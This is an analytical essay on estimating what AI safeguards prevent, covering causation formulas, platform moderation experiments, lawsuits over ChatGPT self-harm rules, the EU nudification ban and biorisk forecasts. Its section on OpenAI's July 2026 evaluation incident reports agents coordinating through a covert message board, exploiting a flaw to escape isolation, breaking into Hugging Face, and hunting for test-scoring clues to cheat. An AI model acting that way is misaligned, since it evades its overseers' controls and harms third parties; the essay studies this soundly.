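If researchers know how much the change raised the risk for a group, they can estimate the probability that it caused a particular case in that group. They start with the relative risk, RR, which is the risk with the change divided by the risk without it. Then

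probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

In the monitoring example, actual misuse rose from 100 cases to 150, so RR is 1.5. Fifty of the 150 cases would not otherwise have happened, and a case picked at random has a one in three chance of being among them.

| Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 100 | 99% |

Civil courts usually require a claimant to show that the defendant's action more likely than not caused the harm. With no other evidence, a victim would have to show that withdrawing the safeguard more than doubled the risk of the crime (a relative risk above 2). If a withdrawal raised the number of crimes from 100 to 150, none of the 150 victims could prove from those figures alone that it caused the crime against them.

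The details of a case can move the probability far from the group average. If logs show that the old filter would have blocked the attacker's requests, and the attacker had tried and failed with every other tool, the harm probably would not have happened without the withdrawal. If the attacker was already using a working alternative, the harm probably would have happened anyway. The formula also assumes that the change did not prevent any harm, an assumption that matters a great deal for chatbots that talk to people in distress.

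### OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation incident

The break-in at Hugging Face is unusual because the developer, OpenAI, later investigated what its missing safeguards would have done. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model could attack software. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had reduced the models' refusals and turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the most the models could do.

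The models worked as agents in isolated environments without direct internet access. Many agents got stuck on their tasks and found a way to leave each other messages in an internal store of software packages. Agents then exploited a previously unknown flaw in the store to reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the store as a message board and about 700 took part in the attack. They seemed to be looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

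OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and supporting software of OpenAI's public products. By the formula, a relative risk of 100 gives a 99 percent probability that the absence of these usual safeguards caused the incident.

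That figure overstates how confident we can be about the incident as a whole. It applies to an individual agent's behavior, and a 100-fold reduction would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers. Seven might have failed, because the agents depended heavily on each other's discoveries, but one successful agent could also have been enough to break in. OpenAI also describes the experiments in its technical report as preliminary. It had told METR that even its own researchers could not access the main model, so the tests may have used a different one.

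The 100-fold drop also came from the product's instructions and software, so it is not evidence of what the classifiers did. ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides*, a security company's commentary, claims that the models reached the internet only because OpenAI had reduced the classifiers, but neither investigation established this. METR thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but its agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether they would have prevented the attack.

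According to OpenAI's technical report, the classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on the hacking test itself as unsafe, so they would probably have stopped the attack by stopping the test. Running the same test with the classifiers on is therefore a poor counterfactual for a company that needs to know what its models can do. A more practical counterfactual is the same test with stronger isolation and someone watching.

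OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but did not run them on this test. It found that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This does not show that the version available at the time would have done so, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for this type of behaviour after the incident. Staff also might not have acted on an alert. On June 27, a security tool had already led staff to agents that were using the package store as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

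Several other causes also pass the but-for test. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which were probably impossible, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Without the impossible tasks, or without the flaw in the package store, there might have been no attack. Dividing the blame into percentages that add up to 100 makes no sense, because removing any one of several necessary causes prevents the whole event.

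OpenAI's full set of production safeguards would very probably have prevented or interrupted the attack, but how much the classifiers alone mattered is much less certain. OpenAI also disclosed separate incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside organisations' cyber tests, again with reduced safeguards. The reduced safeguards may not explain this apparent pattern, because tests with reduced safeguards are also the ones in which developers ask models to hack things. To isolate the effect of the safeguards, researchers would have to compare similar hacking tests with and without them.

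The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. Smalley reports a further allegation that the attack was foreseeable. Foreseeability bears on whether OpenAI was at fault, but whether a particular safeguard would have stopped the agents is a separate question.

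### Lawsuits over self-harm rules

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had talked to ChatGPT at length about suicide, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His family sued OpenAI that August. Their amended complaint, as summarized in *News Alert* (2025), alleges that OpenAI removed suicide-prevention safeguards twice before his death to increase user engagement. It also alleges that the safeguards OpenAI relaxed would have prevented ChatGPT from engaging in conversations about self-harm (Ostrovsky, 2025).

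The allegation concerns OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Gizmodo dates the two changes to May 8, 2024 and February 12, 2025, and reports that the earlier rules would have had ChatGPT decline to answer if suicide came up. According to Futurism, the May 2024 version told the chatbot not to quit the conversation, to let users feel heard, to encourage them to seek support, and to provide crisis resources where applicable. The February 2025 version classed self-harm among "risky situations" that call for extra care. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) dates the alleged weakening to this second change, two months before Raine died.

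Whether these changes weakened a safeguard is debatable. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide can't encourage it, but it may leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to. The family's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that continuing to talk was the danger, because ChatGPT built a relationship with Raine and drew him away from people who could have supported him.

To apply the but-for test, an investigator would first have to establish that the new rules changed what ChatGPT told Raine. A document about intended behaviour is only indirect evidence of this, since models don't always follow it. OpenAI also launched GPT-4o, the model he used, within days of the May 2024 rule change, so a difference in behaviour could have come from the model. OpenAI could test this by replaying his messages to the same model under the old and new rules. The investigator would then have to show that different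 replies would have changed what Raine did, which a replay can't establish.

Counterfactuals other than keeping the old rules may be more informative. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of the messages as self-harm content, and that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. The monitoring apparently detected the risk, but the response was inadequate. An investigator could ask whether Raine would have survived if the flags had led to an intervention, such as a message to his parents, regardless of what the Model Spec required.

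Data on other users could help, but the formula for the probability of causation gives only a minimum when a change helps some people and harms others. Suppose 20 people in some group would die by suicide under an old rule that makes the chatbot refuse. A new rule that keeps it talking saves ten of them but leads to the deaths of ten people outside the original 20. Twenty people die under either rule, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, even though half of the deaths under the new rule would not have happened under the old one.

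More lawsuits have followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death, and Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three further suits against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations, and their number is a poor measure of harm. A family can sue only if it finds the conversations, and publicity about one case prompts other families to look. Lawsuits also leave out cases where a chatbot persuaded someone to call a helpline. And because ChatGPT has so many users, some will die by suicide for reasons unrelated to it.

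A court ruling may not settle the causal question either. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. A judge could accept these arguments without deciding whether a stricter safeguard would have prevented the shooting, and a settlement would also leave that question open. The lawsuit could still help researchers, because a court can order a company to hand over chat logs and internal tests that it would otherwise keep private.

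## Experiments that could measure a safeguard's effect in live use

Investigators who rely on incident records and lawsuits have to guess what would have happened with a different safeguard. A company can remove much of that guesswork by deciding in advance which users get a safeguard, or where or when it applies. Laboratory uplift trials do this with recruited participants and set tasks, and social media platforms have done it with their ordinary users.

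### Adding a safeguard at random

In the most reliable design, a company gives an extra safeguard to randomly chosen users, leaves everyone else with the existing ones, and compares the harm in the two groups. The comparison is valid only if one group's safeguard does not affect the other group and the company detects misuse equally well in both. It fails when harm is so rare that neither group has enough cases to compare.

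Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024), in *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, ran a randomized trial on Reddit. Moderators of 33 communities wrote rules, such as a requirement that titles end with a question mark, and software checked each post against them while the user was drafting it. The researchers randomly assigned 97,616 users to write with or without these checks. Users with the checks submitted 13 percent fewer posts, and Reddit's automatic moderator removed their posts 35 percent less often. The number of posts that stayed up for at least 72 hours rose by 5.8 percent, so the checks evidently helped people follow the rules and did not just discourage them from posting.

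An AI company could run the same kind of trial but would need to measure a different outcome. Counting accepted and blocked requests would not be enough, because someone who rewords a request for malicious code until it passes has evaded the filter, while a Reddit user who rewrites a post until it passes has usually done what the moderators wanted. Reviewers who do not know which group a conversation came from could judge whether the user got harmful help, but researchers would still have to find out what the user did with it.

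What people write to a chatbot can be a poor guide to what they do later. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that invited Reddit users whose toxic comments moderators had removed to discuss their behaviour with a chatbot. About 12 percent agreed, and the researchers randomly assigned these 893 people to a chatbot or to a control group that had no conversation. With the gentler of two approaches, 34 percent of conversations included some self-reflection, and some users promised to change. But over four weeks, the chatbot groups did not differ significantly from the control group in toxicity, further removals by moderators or any other measure.

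Foote and colleagues suggest that participants may have wanted to look good, or that the most reflective ones rarely posted toxic comments anyway. The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect. Its first wave had 396 people in four groups, about 100 in each if the groups were equal. If half the control group had another comment removed, a trial of that size would probably miss a reduction of less than about 14 percentage points.

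### Introducing a safeguard in stages

A company that eventually wants to protect everyone can introduce a safeguard in some regions first and compare the change in harm there with the change elsewhere, as the study of phone pouches did with schools. This works only if harm would have followed parallel trends without the safeguard, so the comparison fails if something else affects harm in one region during the study, such as an election or a new law. It also fails if users avoid the safeguard by appearing to be in another country.

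The petition site Change.org created a comparison of this kind when it released an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before releasing it in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* that petitions in the four countries had followed similar trends before the first release. With the tool, the median petition grew by 54 words, or 49 percent, and its vocabulary became more varied. Independent raters also judged petitions by people with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive.

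The petitions were no more successful. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to Australia (95 percent interval, −6.4 to +1.3). This is good evidence against a large benefit, but it does not establish that the tool did harm. Before the release, longer petitions with richer vocabulary had tended to do better, so anyone who judged the tool only by the text it helped produce would have expected it to work. A study that measures only the model's replies could misjudge a safeguard in the same way.

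Australia was the only comparison country in the main analysis, so a single event there could have distorted the result. Corpus and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a synthetic control that also drew on New Zealand and India, and got consistent results. A company introducing a safeguard could go further by randomly choosing which countries get it first. If it started where misuse was rising fastest, the trends in those countries and the others would have differed even without the safeguard.

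### Comparing cases around a threshold

Many filters give each request or post a score and act only if the score exceeds a fixed threshold. Cases just above and just below the threshold are nearly identical, but the filter blocks only those above it. Researchers can therefore compare outcomes for the two groups without changing anything for users.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) adapts a method that social scientists call regression discontinuity to Facebook's automatic moderation, using 412 million comments by US adults. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, and it deleted comments above a higher threshold and warned their writers. For each user, the researchers took the first comment that scored within five percentage points of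 a threshold and counted how many of the user's later comments Facebook hid or deleted.

The threshold was not absolute. Facebook could delete a lower-scoring comment after a user reported it, and other systems sometimes spared a higher-scoring one. The researchers allowed for this by calculating

effect of deletion = jump in the outcome at the threshold ÷ jump in the share deleted at the threshold

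Suppose users just above the threshold average 0.06 fewer later violations than those just below it, and the share of comments deleted jumps from 20 to 70 percent at the threshold. Deletion then prevents an average of 0.12 violations (0.06 ÷ 0.5) for each user whose comment Facebook deleted because of its score.

Among users without a recent violation, deleting comments reduced later violations by 0.12 per person over a week, compared with an average of 0.23 for users just below the threshold. These users also posted 4.6 fewer comments, from an average of 13, which explains much of the first week's drop in violations. The effect on commenting faded within a few weeks, but the effect on violations lasted at least 28 days. Hiding comments had no detectable effect. Since Facebook's own systems counted the violations, some of the improvement could also come from users who learned to word threats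 in ways the classifier missed.

An AI company could apply the method to accounts whose requests scored just above or below its blocking threshold. It would have to use each account's first such request, because a blocked user may try again with different wording. The method assumes that users cannot control their scores precisely and that nothing else changes at the threshold. If blocking a request also alerts investigators, for example, the result combines the effects of the block and the investigation.

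The estimate applies only near the threshold, where many requests will be ambiguous and many users innocent. It could help a company decide whether to raise the threshold from 0.80 to 0.82, but not whether to remove the filter, because removing it would also let through requests that score 0.99.

### Switching a filter on and off

For a low-stakes harm, such as crude insults in a chatbot's replies, a company could turn a filter on in some weeks and off in others, then compare the two. This compares each user with themselves, and repeated switches make it unlikely that one outside event explains the result. The company would choose the dates at random beforehand, unlike X, which restricted Grok in response to a scandal. Four weeks on and four weeks off can be arranged in 70 ways, so a filter with no effect would produce the most favourable result of the 70 only about 1.4 percent of the time.

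The design assumes that what happens in one week does not affect the next. This is reasonable for insults, which are over once the chatbot delivers them, but not for instructions, which someone can get in an unfiltered week and use later. Users may also postpone requests until the filter is off. If they make 100 harmful requests a week and delay 20 of them, the company will count 80 in a filtered week and 120 in an unfiltered one, even though the filter prevented none. A company could reduce the problem by keeping the schedule secret and excluding the first days after each switch from the analysis.

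### Why companies should rarely remove safeguards at random

Adding a safeguard in a trial leaves nobody less protected than before, but removing one deliberately exposes people to harm. Many of those people, such as the person shown in a fake nude image, do not use the product and cannot consent. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues add that malicious users could exploit gaps in moderation that a company created at random. Adding a safeguard can also do harm, by blocking legitimate work or upsetting people, but the company can usually detect this quickly and reverse it.

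However, a trial that strengthens safeguards at random doesn't directly measure the effect of removing them. Suppose an existing filter stops 90 of 100 harmful requests and a new one stops half of the remaining ten. A trial of the new filter would show that it stops five requests, but removing the old one could let through up to 90 more.

Randomly removing a safeguard is easier to defend when a company is about to loosen it for everyone anyway. If the company starts with a randomly chosen tenth of users, fewer people are at risk while it learns what happens. But a company could call any experiment the first stage of a planned change. An outside board should confirm that the company had already decided to make the change, and decide in advance how much harm would require stopping the trial.

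It is indefensible to run an experiment that gives one group less protection than the company could provide against harms such as weapons that could kill many people, sexual images of children and encouragement of suicide. Stopping the experiment early cannot reverse a death or recover an image that has spread online. Once there is good evidence that a new safeguard prevents such harm, even keeping a control group on the old one is indefensible. Companies can still compare versions they believe to be equally protective, such as two wordings of a warning. The effect of publishing a model's weights also can't be tested by experiment, because publication is irreversible.

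### Spillover, extra accounts and later harm

All these designs work less well when users affect each other. On Facebook, deleting a comment in a short thread also reduced later violations by other participants. In a trial that assigned moderation to individual users, this would improve the control group's behaviour and make moderation look less effective than it was. If blocked users ask friends in the control group to make requests for them, the control group's misuse rises and the safeguard looks more effective than it is.

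Researchers can limit spillover by assigning whole schools, companies or towns to one version of the safeguard. But people in the same place tend to behave alike, so each additional person provides less new information. The required number of participants grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people in each cluster and ρ measures how similar they are. With 50 users per school and a ρ of 0.02, the trial needs almost twice as many people.

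A user with several accounts can weaken the comparison further. If a company randomly assigns half of all accounts to a stricter filter, someone with three accounts has a 7 in 8 chance of having at least one without it. Assigning by device, phone number or payment card would help, but would not stop a careful criminal. Analysts should also count people in the group they were first assigned to. Otherwise those who evade the filter would count as unprotected users, and the filter would look better than it is.

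A trial also has to track users for long enough for the harm to occur. Four weeks may be enough for insults, but most trials would end before an attack that takes 20 weeks to prepare. A company could keep the groups separate for longer, or give both groups the same safeguards and continue to track what they do.

The most serious outcomes usually happen outside the product, but researchers can track some of them through panels of people who agree to have their browsing recorded. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) used a US desktop panel to study what happened after OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts on February 5, 2025. They compared households that already used ChatGPT without an account with households that had used Google's Gemini. ChatGPT use rose. Use of conventional search engines, which OpenAI could not have measured from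 its own logs, showed no detectable change overall but fell by 36 percent among households that had previously searched less.

Even a panel this large would be of little use for studying rare crimes. If one household in 10,000 contained a would-be attacker, the 45,386 households that Shi and colleagues followed would include four or five.

### What developers would have to share

Outside researchers often lack basic facts about who had which version of a product. Change.org tested its tool on some users for 26 weeks before the full release, but Corpus and colleagues had to leave those weeks out of their main estimates because they did not know who had access. To study a safeguard, they would need:

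- the dates and settings of every change, ahead of time where possible, including tests on small groups;
- a record of which accounts had which version, with linked accounts marked;
- filter scores for allowed requests as well as blocked ones;
- counts of total use, repeated attempts, bans and confirmed misuse;
- a random sample of conversations from each group for independent review.

Companies would also have to disclose experiments that found no effect, or the published record would make safeguards look better than they are.

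Most of this does not require handing over private conversations. Researchers can send their code to the company, which runs it on its own servers and returns totals, while an independent auditor checks that the company used the right data. The Facebook study used de-identified data, and the researchers viewed no individual records. A company can also withhold totals for very small groups or add a little random noise to the totals. An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 10,000 but makes a count of 12 useless, so vetted researchers studying rare harms need to see exact figures in a secure room.

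Companies have not always cooperated voluntarily. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*, the European Commission fined X 120 million euros in 2025 under the Digital Services Act, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data, and Meta attaches burdensome rules to its access tool. Shi and colleagues note that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the same law in August 2026. This may give researchers a legal route to some of OpenAI's data, though a search-engine designation may not cover everything people do with a chatbot.

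### The June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Government rule changes also create comparisons. The US order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from June 12 to July 1, 2026 has some features of a good natural experiment. It was sudden, it was reversed within three weeks, and the government acted because of a reported jailbreak, not a rise in attacks.

The suspension is a poor test of safeguards because Anthropic withdrew the models together with their safeguards. It could show at most how much harm the models added with safeguards in place. The public had had access to Fable 5 for less than two weeks, so there is almost no earlier period for comparison. The suspension also applied to everyone, so no group kept access for comparison. Anthropic added a new system for detecting jailbreaks before it restored access, so the original conditions did not return when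 the suspension ended. Defenders lost the models too, which could have made attacks more successful even if fewer people attempted them.

The period was also too short. If 200 AI-assisted attacks were discovered each month, about 127 would be discovered in 19 days, and only a fall of about a third would be likely to stand out from chance variation. New models that few people had used could hardly have been behind that many attacks.

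The withdrawal is more useful for measuring substitution. Anthropic could take the accounts it had blocked for suspicious requests on Fable 5 and check how many made similar requests to its older models during the suspension. Accounts that had used only the older models would show how much such requests were rising anyway. The comparison would miss people who moved to another company's model.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

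On December 2, 2026, the EU began to apply a ban on AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers tools built for this purpose and other systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such images (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). Such measures can include safe prompt design and abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The law requires stronger safeguards in one part of the world from a known date, and researchers can study it without putting anyone at risk.

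The law has changed little so far. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online that day, despite possible fines of 35 million euros or 7 percent of global turnover. The ten sites received more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. A site that is still online isn't necessarily breaking the law, because it might have added safeguards, but Mantzarlis (2026) cautions in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nobody can verify what safeguards the sites have.

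Visits were also rising quickly before the ban. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reported just over 10 million visits to ten top sites in October 2025. The two lists of sites may differ, but with growth that fast, a simple before-and-after comparison can't isolate the ban's effect.

Blocked users should find it easy to switch to another tool. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reports that new users of such tools need only an email address and get their first few images free. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* found that new versions quickly replace tools that go offline. In a study that followed only the ten sites, a change of name could therefore look like a fall in use.

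Other changes complicate the comparison. A duty to watermark AI-generated content started on the same day (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *AI Act*), and the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep these apps from spreading (Euronews, *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect*, 2026). The study would therefore measure the combined effect of these measures. Italy had already restricted one popular site, ClothOff, in October 2025 (Liguori and Ciapparelli, *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff*, 2025).

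Enforcement may differ within the EU. A press release by Green politicians, *Nudifier-Verbot startet in 7 Tagen* (Grüne, 2026), identified three member states, including Austria, that had no basis for enforcing the ban. These states could serve as an additional comparison group, but a weak one, because a site that closes under pressure from one country usually disappears in the others too.

### A study plan for the EU ban

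Researchers should publish their plan before they look at any data from after December 2. Otherwise they could try several outcomes and groups of countries, and report whichever combination gave the most striking result. Corpus and colleagues registered their main analysis in advance for this reason. A plan for the EU ban could read as follows:

- Use of the tools: monthly visits from each country to all websites and apps that offer to undress people in photos, per 100,000 internet users. Researchers search for new tools every month by a fixed procedure. They use panels that record a device's true location, so that a user in France who appears to be in Canada still counts as French.
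- Harm: the share of people aged 16 to 24 who report that someone made a fake nude image of them in the past six months. Surveys in December 2026 and December 2027 ask about June to November of each year.
- Comparison group: all countries outside the European Economic Area with at least 100,000 visits to the ten leading sites in October 2026. The plan excludes the United States and Britain, along with any country that introduces a similar law before the study ends.
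- Time window: visits from February to November 2027, compared with the same months of 2026. This avoids both the Grok scandal of January 2026 and the first weeks of the ban, and compares like seasons.
- Enforcement: a weekly check, from several EU countries, of whether each tool opens and will undress a computer-generated adult.

The plan excludes the United States and Britain because both have new rules that require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026, *Targeted and Ignored*). Those rules could reduce use of the tools in the comparison group and hide an effect of the EU ban.

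The effect on visits is

change = (EU visits after ÷ EU visits before) ÷ (comparison visits after ÷ comparison visits before) − 1

If EU visits rise by half while visits elsewhere double, EU visits have fallen 25 percent relative to visits elsewhere (1.5 ÷ 2 − 1). The researchers would repeat the calculation for earlier dates on which no ban began, to see how large a gap can arise by chance. They would also repeat it without Italy. One site's decision to block European visitors affects all 27 member states, so the researchers should not treat them as independent experiments.

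If 2 percent of young people reported an image before the ban, the survey would need about 86,000 interviews, 21,600 in each of the four groups, to detect a fall to 1.5 percent relative to the comparison countries. A cheaper measure already exists for politicians. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. But only eight of the 50 still had manipulated images online, and old images can stay up for years, so the count would fall slowly even if fewer new ones appeared.

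The researchers would commit to these interpretations before seeing the results:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Visits and reported victims both fall by at least 25% relative to the comparison countries, and both 95% intervals exclude zero | The ban reduced harm |
| Visits fall by that much, but the interval for victims rules out a 25% fall | The ban reduced use of known tools without a comparable reduction in harm |
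| Tools that had received at least half of EU visits stop working there, but the intervals for visits and victims both rule out a 25% fall | Blocking tools had little effect, probably because users switched |
| Tools that had received more than half of EU visits still work there, and neither measure falls | The ban was not enforced well enough to test whether blocking works |
| Anything else | Inconclusive |

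## Catastrophes too rare to count

Researchers can study the EU's nudification ban because people make fake nude images every day. The largest risks don't provide such frequent cases. No one is known to have used an AI system to start an epidemic, for example. If the chance is a fraction of a percent a year, the world could go a century without such an epidemic whether or not AI companies keep their biology filters.

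### What an empty record rules out

Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability, p, every year, and one year's luck does not affect the next. The chance of n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. An empty record counts against a high rate, because a long run of luck would then be unlikely. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one at which such a run would happen 5 percent of the time:

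(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or approximately p = 3 ÷ n

If no catastrophe has occurred in n years, the 95 percent upper limit on the annual rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Twenty years without a catastrophe still allow an annual rate of up to about 15 percent. The limit falls to 1.5 percent after 200 such years and to 0.3 percent after 1,000. OpenAI released ChatGPT only four years ago, and the approximation is rough for so short a record. The exact formula gives a limit of 53 percent a year, which is higher than any rate that anyone seriously believes.

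If each catastrophe kills at least 100,000 people, the difference between an annual risk of 0.3 percent and one of 1.5 percent is at least 1,200 expected deaths a year (0.012 × 100,000). Counting catastrophes will not show which figure is right in time to be useful. A catastrophe this year would be five times as likely under the higher figure, but someone who had thought the lower one nine times as likely to be right would still favour the lower figure, by 9 to 5.

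Quiet years are much weaker evidence. Each one favours the lower figure by 0.997 to 0.985, or about 1.01 to 1, and ten of them by only 1.13 to 1. To favour it 20 to 1, the world would need n quiet years, where

(0.997 ÷ 0.985)ⁿ = 20, so n = ln 20 ÷ ln(0.997 ÷ 0.985) ≈ 247

Even this assumes that the risk stays constant for 247 years, but developers release more capable models every few months. Researchers can't shorten the wait by comparing countries, since epidemics cross borders. If an epidemic did occur, investigators would still have to find out whether it began with an attack or a laboratory accident, whether an AI system helped, and whether a safeguard would have stopped it.

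### The July 2025 forecasts

Without counts, companies and governments rely on judgement. The best-known attempt to collect such judgements systematically is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, which tests ways of making predictions. According to TIME, the institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, between December 2024 and February 2025. It asked them how likely a human-caused epidemic was to kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI reached certain capabilities or governments and companies took certain precautions.

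The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives these medians for the experts:

| Scenario | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

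The superforecasters gave similar answers about how AI capabilities would change the risk.

The fall to 0.4 percent is from 1.25 percent, and it assumes two kinds of precaution together. Developers would keep the weights of leading models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and the law would require companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and what they ask for. News reports set the 0.4 percent beside 1.5 percent, a figure from a different scenario, so readers can easily mistake 1.5 percent for the starting point.

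The summary gives no figure for either precaution alone, so we can't tell how much of the 0.85-point fall is due to AI safeguards. Even with those figures, the answer could depend on which precaution was introduced first. Suppose each precaution, on its own, would multiply the risk by 0.57. AI safeguards introduced first would cut the risk from 1.25 to 0.71 percent, a fall of 0.54 points. If DNA screening were already in place, they would cut it from 0.71 to 0.4 percent, a fall of 0.31 points.

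The safeguards therefore matter more where DNA screening is weak. Screening was not mandatory in the United States when Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, signed an open letter asking policymakers to require it. A company that wants to loosen an anti-jailbreak filter on a closed model would need a still narrower estimate, because the forecast also groups that filter with a ban on publishing weights.

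The condition for the 1.5 percent forecast was met almost immediately. In April 2025, tests by SecureBio and the institute showed that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team of virologists, which most participants had not expected before 2030. Taken literally, the forecasts then implied a fivefold rise in risk. But when the institute surveyed another panel later that year, the median forecast for a similar catastrophe was still 0.3 percent. The lower figure may reflect the change of panel or the bioweapon filters Anthropic had added in the meantime. The first panel may also have assumed that an AI able to pass the test so early would be more useful in a laboratory than o3 turned out to be.

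### How the forecasters did on the Active Site trial

That second panel had a chance to check its judgement against a result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the Active Site trial, in which novices with AI completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than novices without it. Most overestimated both groups:

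| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate about how many novices would succeed, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But they were closer than the superforecasters on the relative benefit of AI, which matters most for a safeguard. The virologists' median forecasts imply that AI would raise success by a third, while the superforecasters' imply that it would double it. The groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

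Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. This survey counted outbreaks, including accidental ones, that kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Among the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's result, the estimate fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent.

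Parry and colleagues also asked how the risk would change if a future trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. With that fivefold uplift, the median risk roughly doubled, from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. If half the participants succeeded, it was 1.3 percent. Risk would rise more slowly than skill because accidents and trained scientists can also cause outbreaks, and because an attacker has to do more than make a virus.

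Removing safeguards in such a world could add more than 0.4 points of risk. The forecasters were predicting events in the real world, where most people would use guarded models, while the trial would measure unguarded ones. Their 0.7 percent may therefore already allow for the protection that safeguards give.

### How far to trust expert judgement

A company that removes a biology filter acts as if the added risk were tolerable, whether or not it estimates that risk. An explicit forecast at least lets other people see and dispute that assumption. Experts who make such forecasts can also use knowledge missing from incident databases, such as how often a laboratory procedure fails.

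A second estimate gives the institute's figures some support. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) covers only attacks by individuals or groups of up to five that start an epidemic killing more than 10,000 people. Righetti multiplied estimates of how many people could make a virus, how many of them would try each year, and how often an attempt would cause an epidemic. If AI enabled another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped with attack plans, the annual risk would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model put the rise at 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

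This is less independent than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, the institute had recommended the five superforecasters, and Righetti had co-authored the institute's study. He says, though, that he did not know the study's baseline figure when he made his own estimate.

The estimates are also very uncertain. Righetti gives a 90 percent range of 0.15 to 13 percent for the higher risk. Among his reviewers, the typical range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths, because each step added more guesswork. In the Active Site survey, the middle half of the first forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, or from one outbreak in 20,000 years to one in 100 years.

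Other panels have been far more pessimistic. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts put the chance of catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 above 10 percent for 18 of 24 AI risks. Examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those estimates are right, we should expect at least 1.8 catastrophes by 2030, unless one event counts under several risks. The outcomes are too different to compare directly with the epidemic forecasts, but this prediction can at least be checked after 2030.

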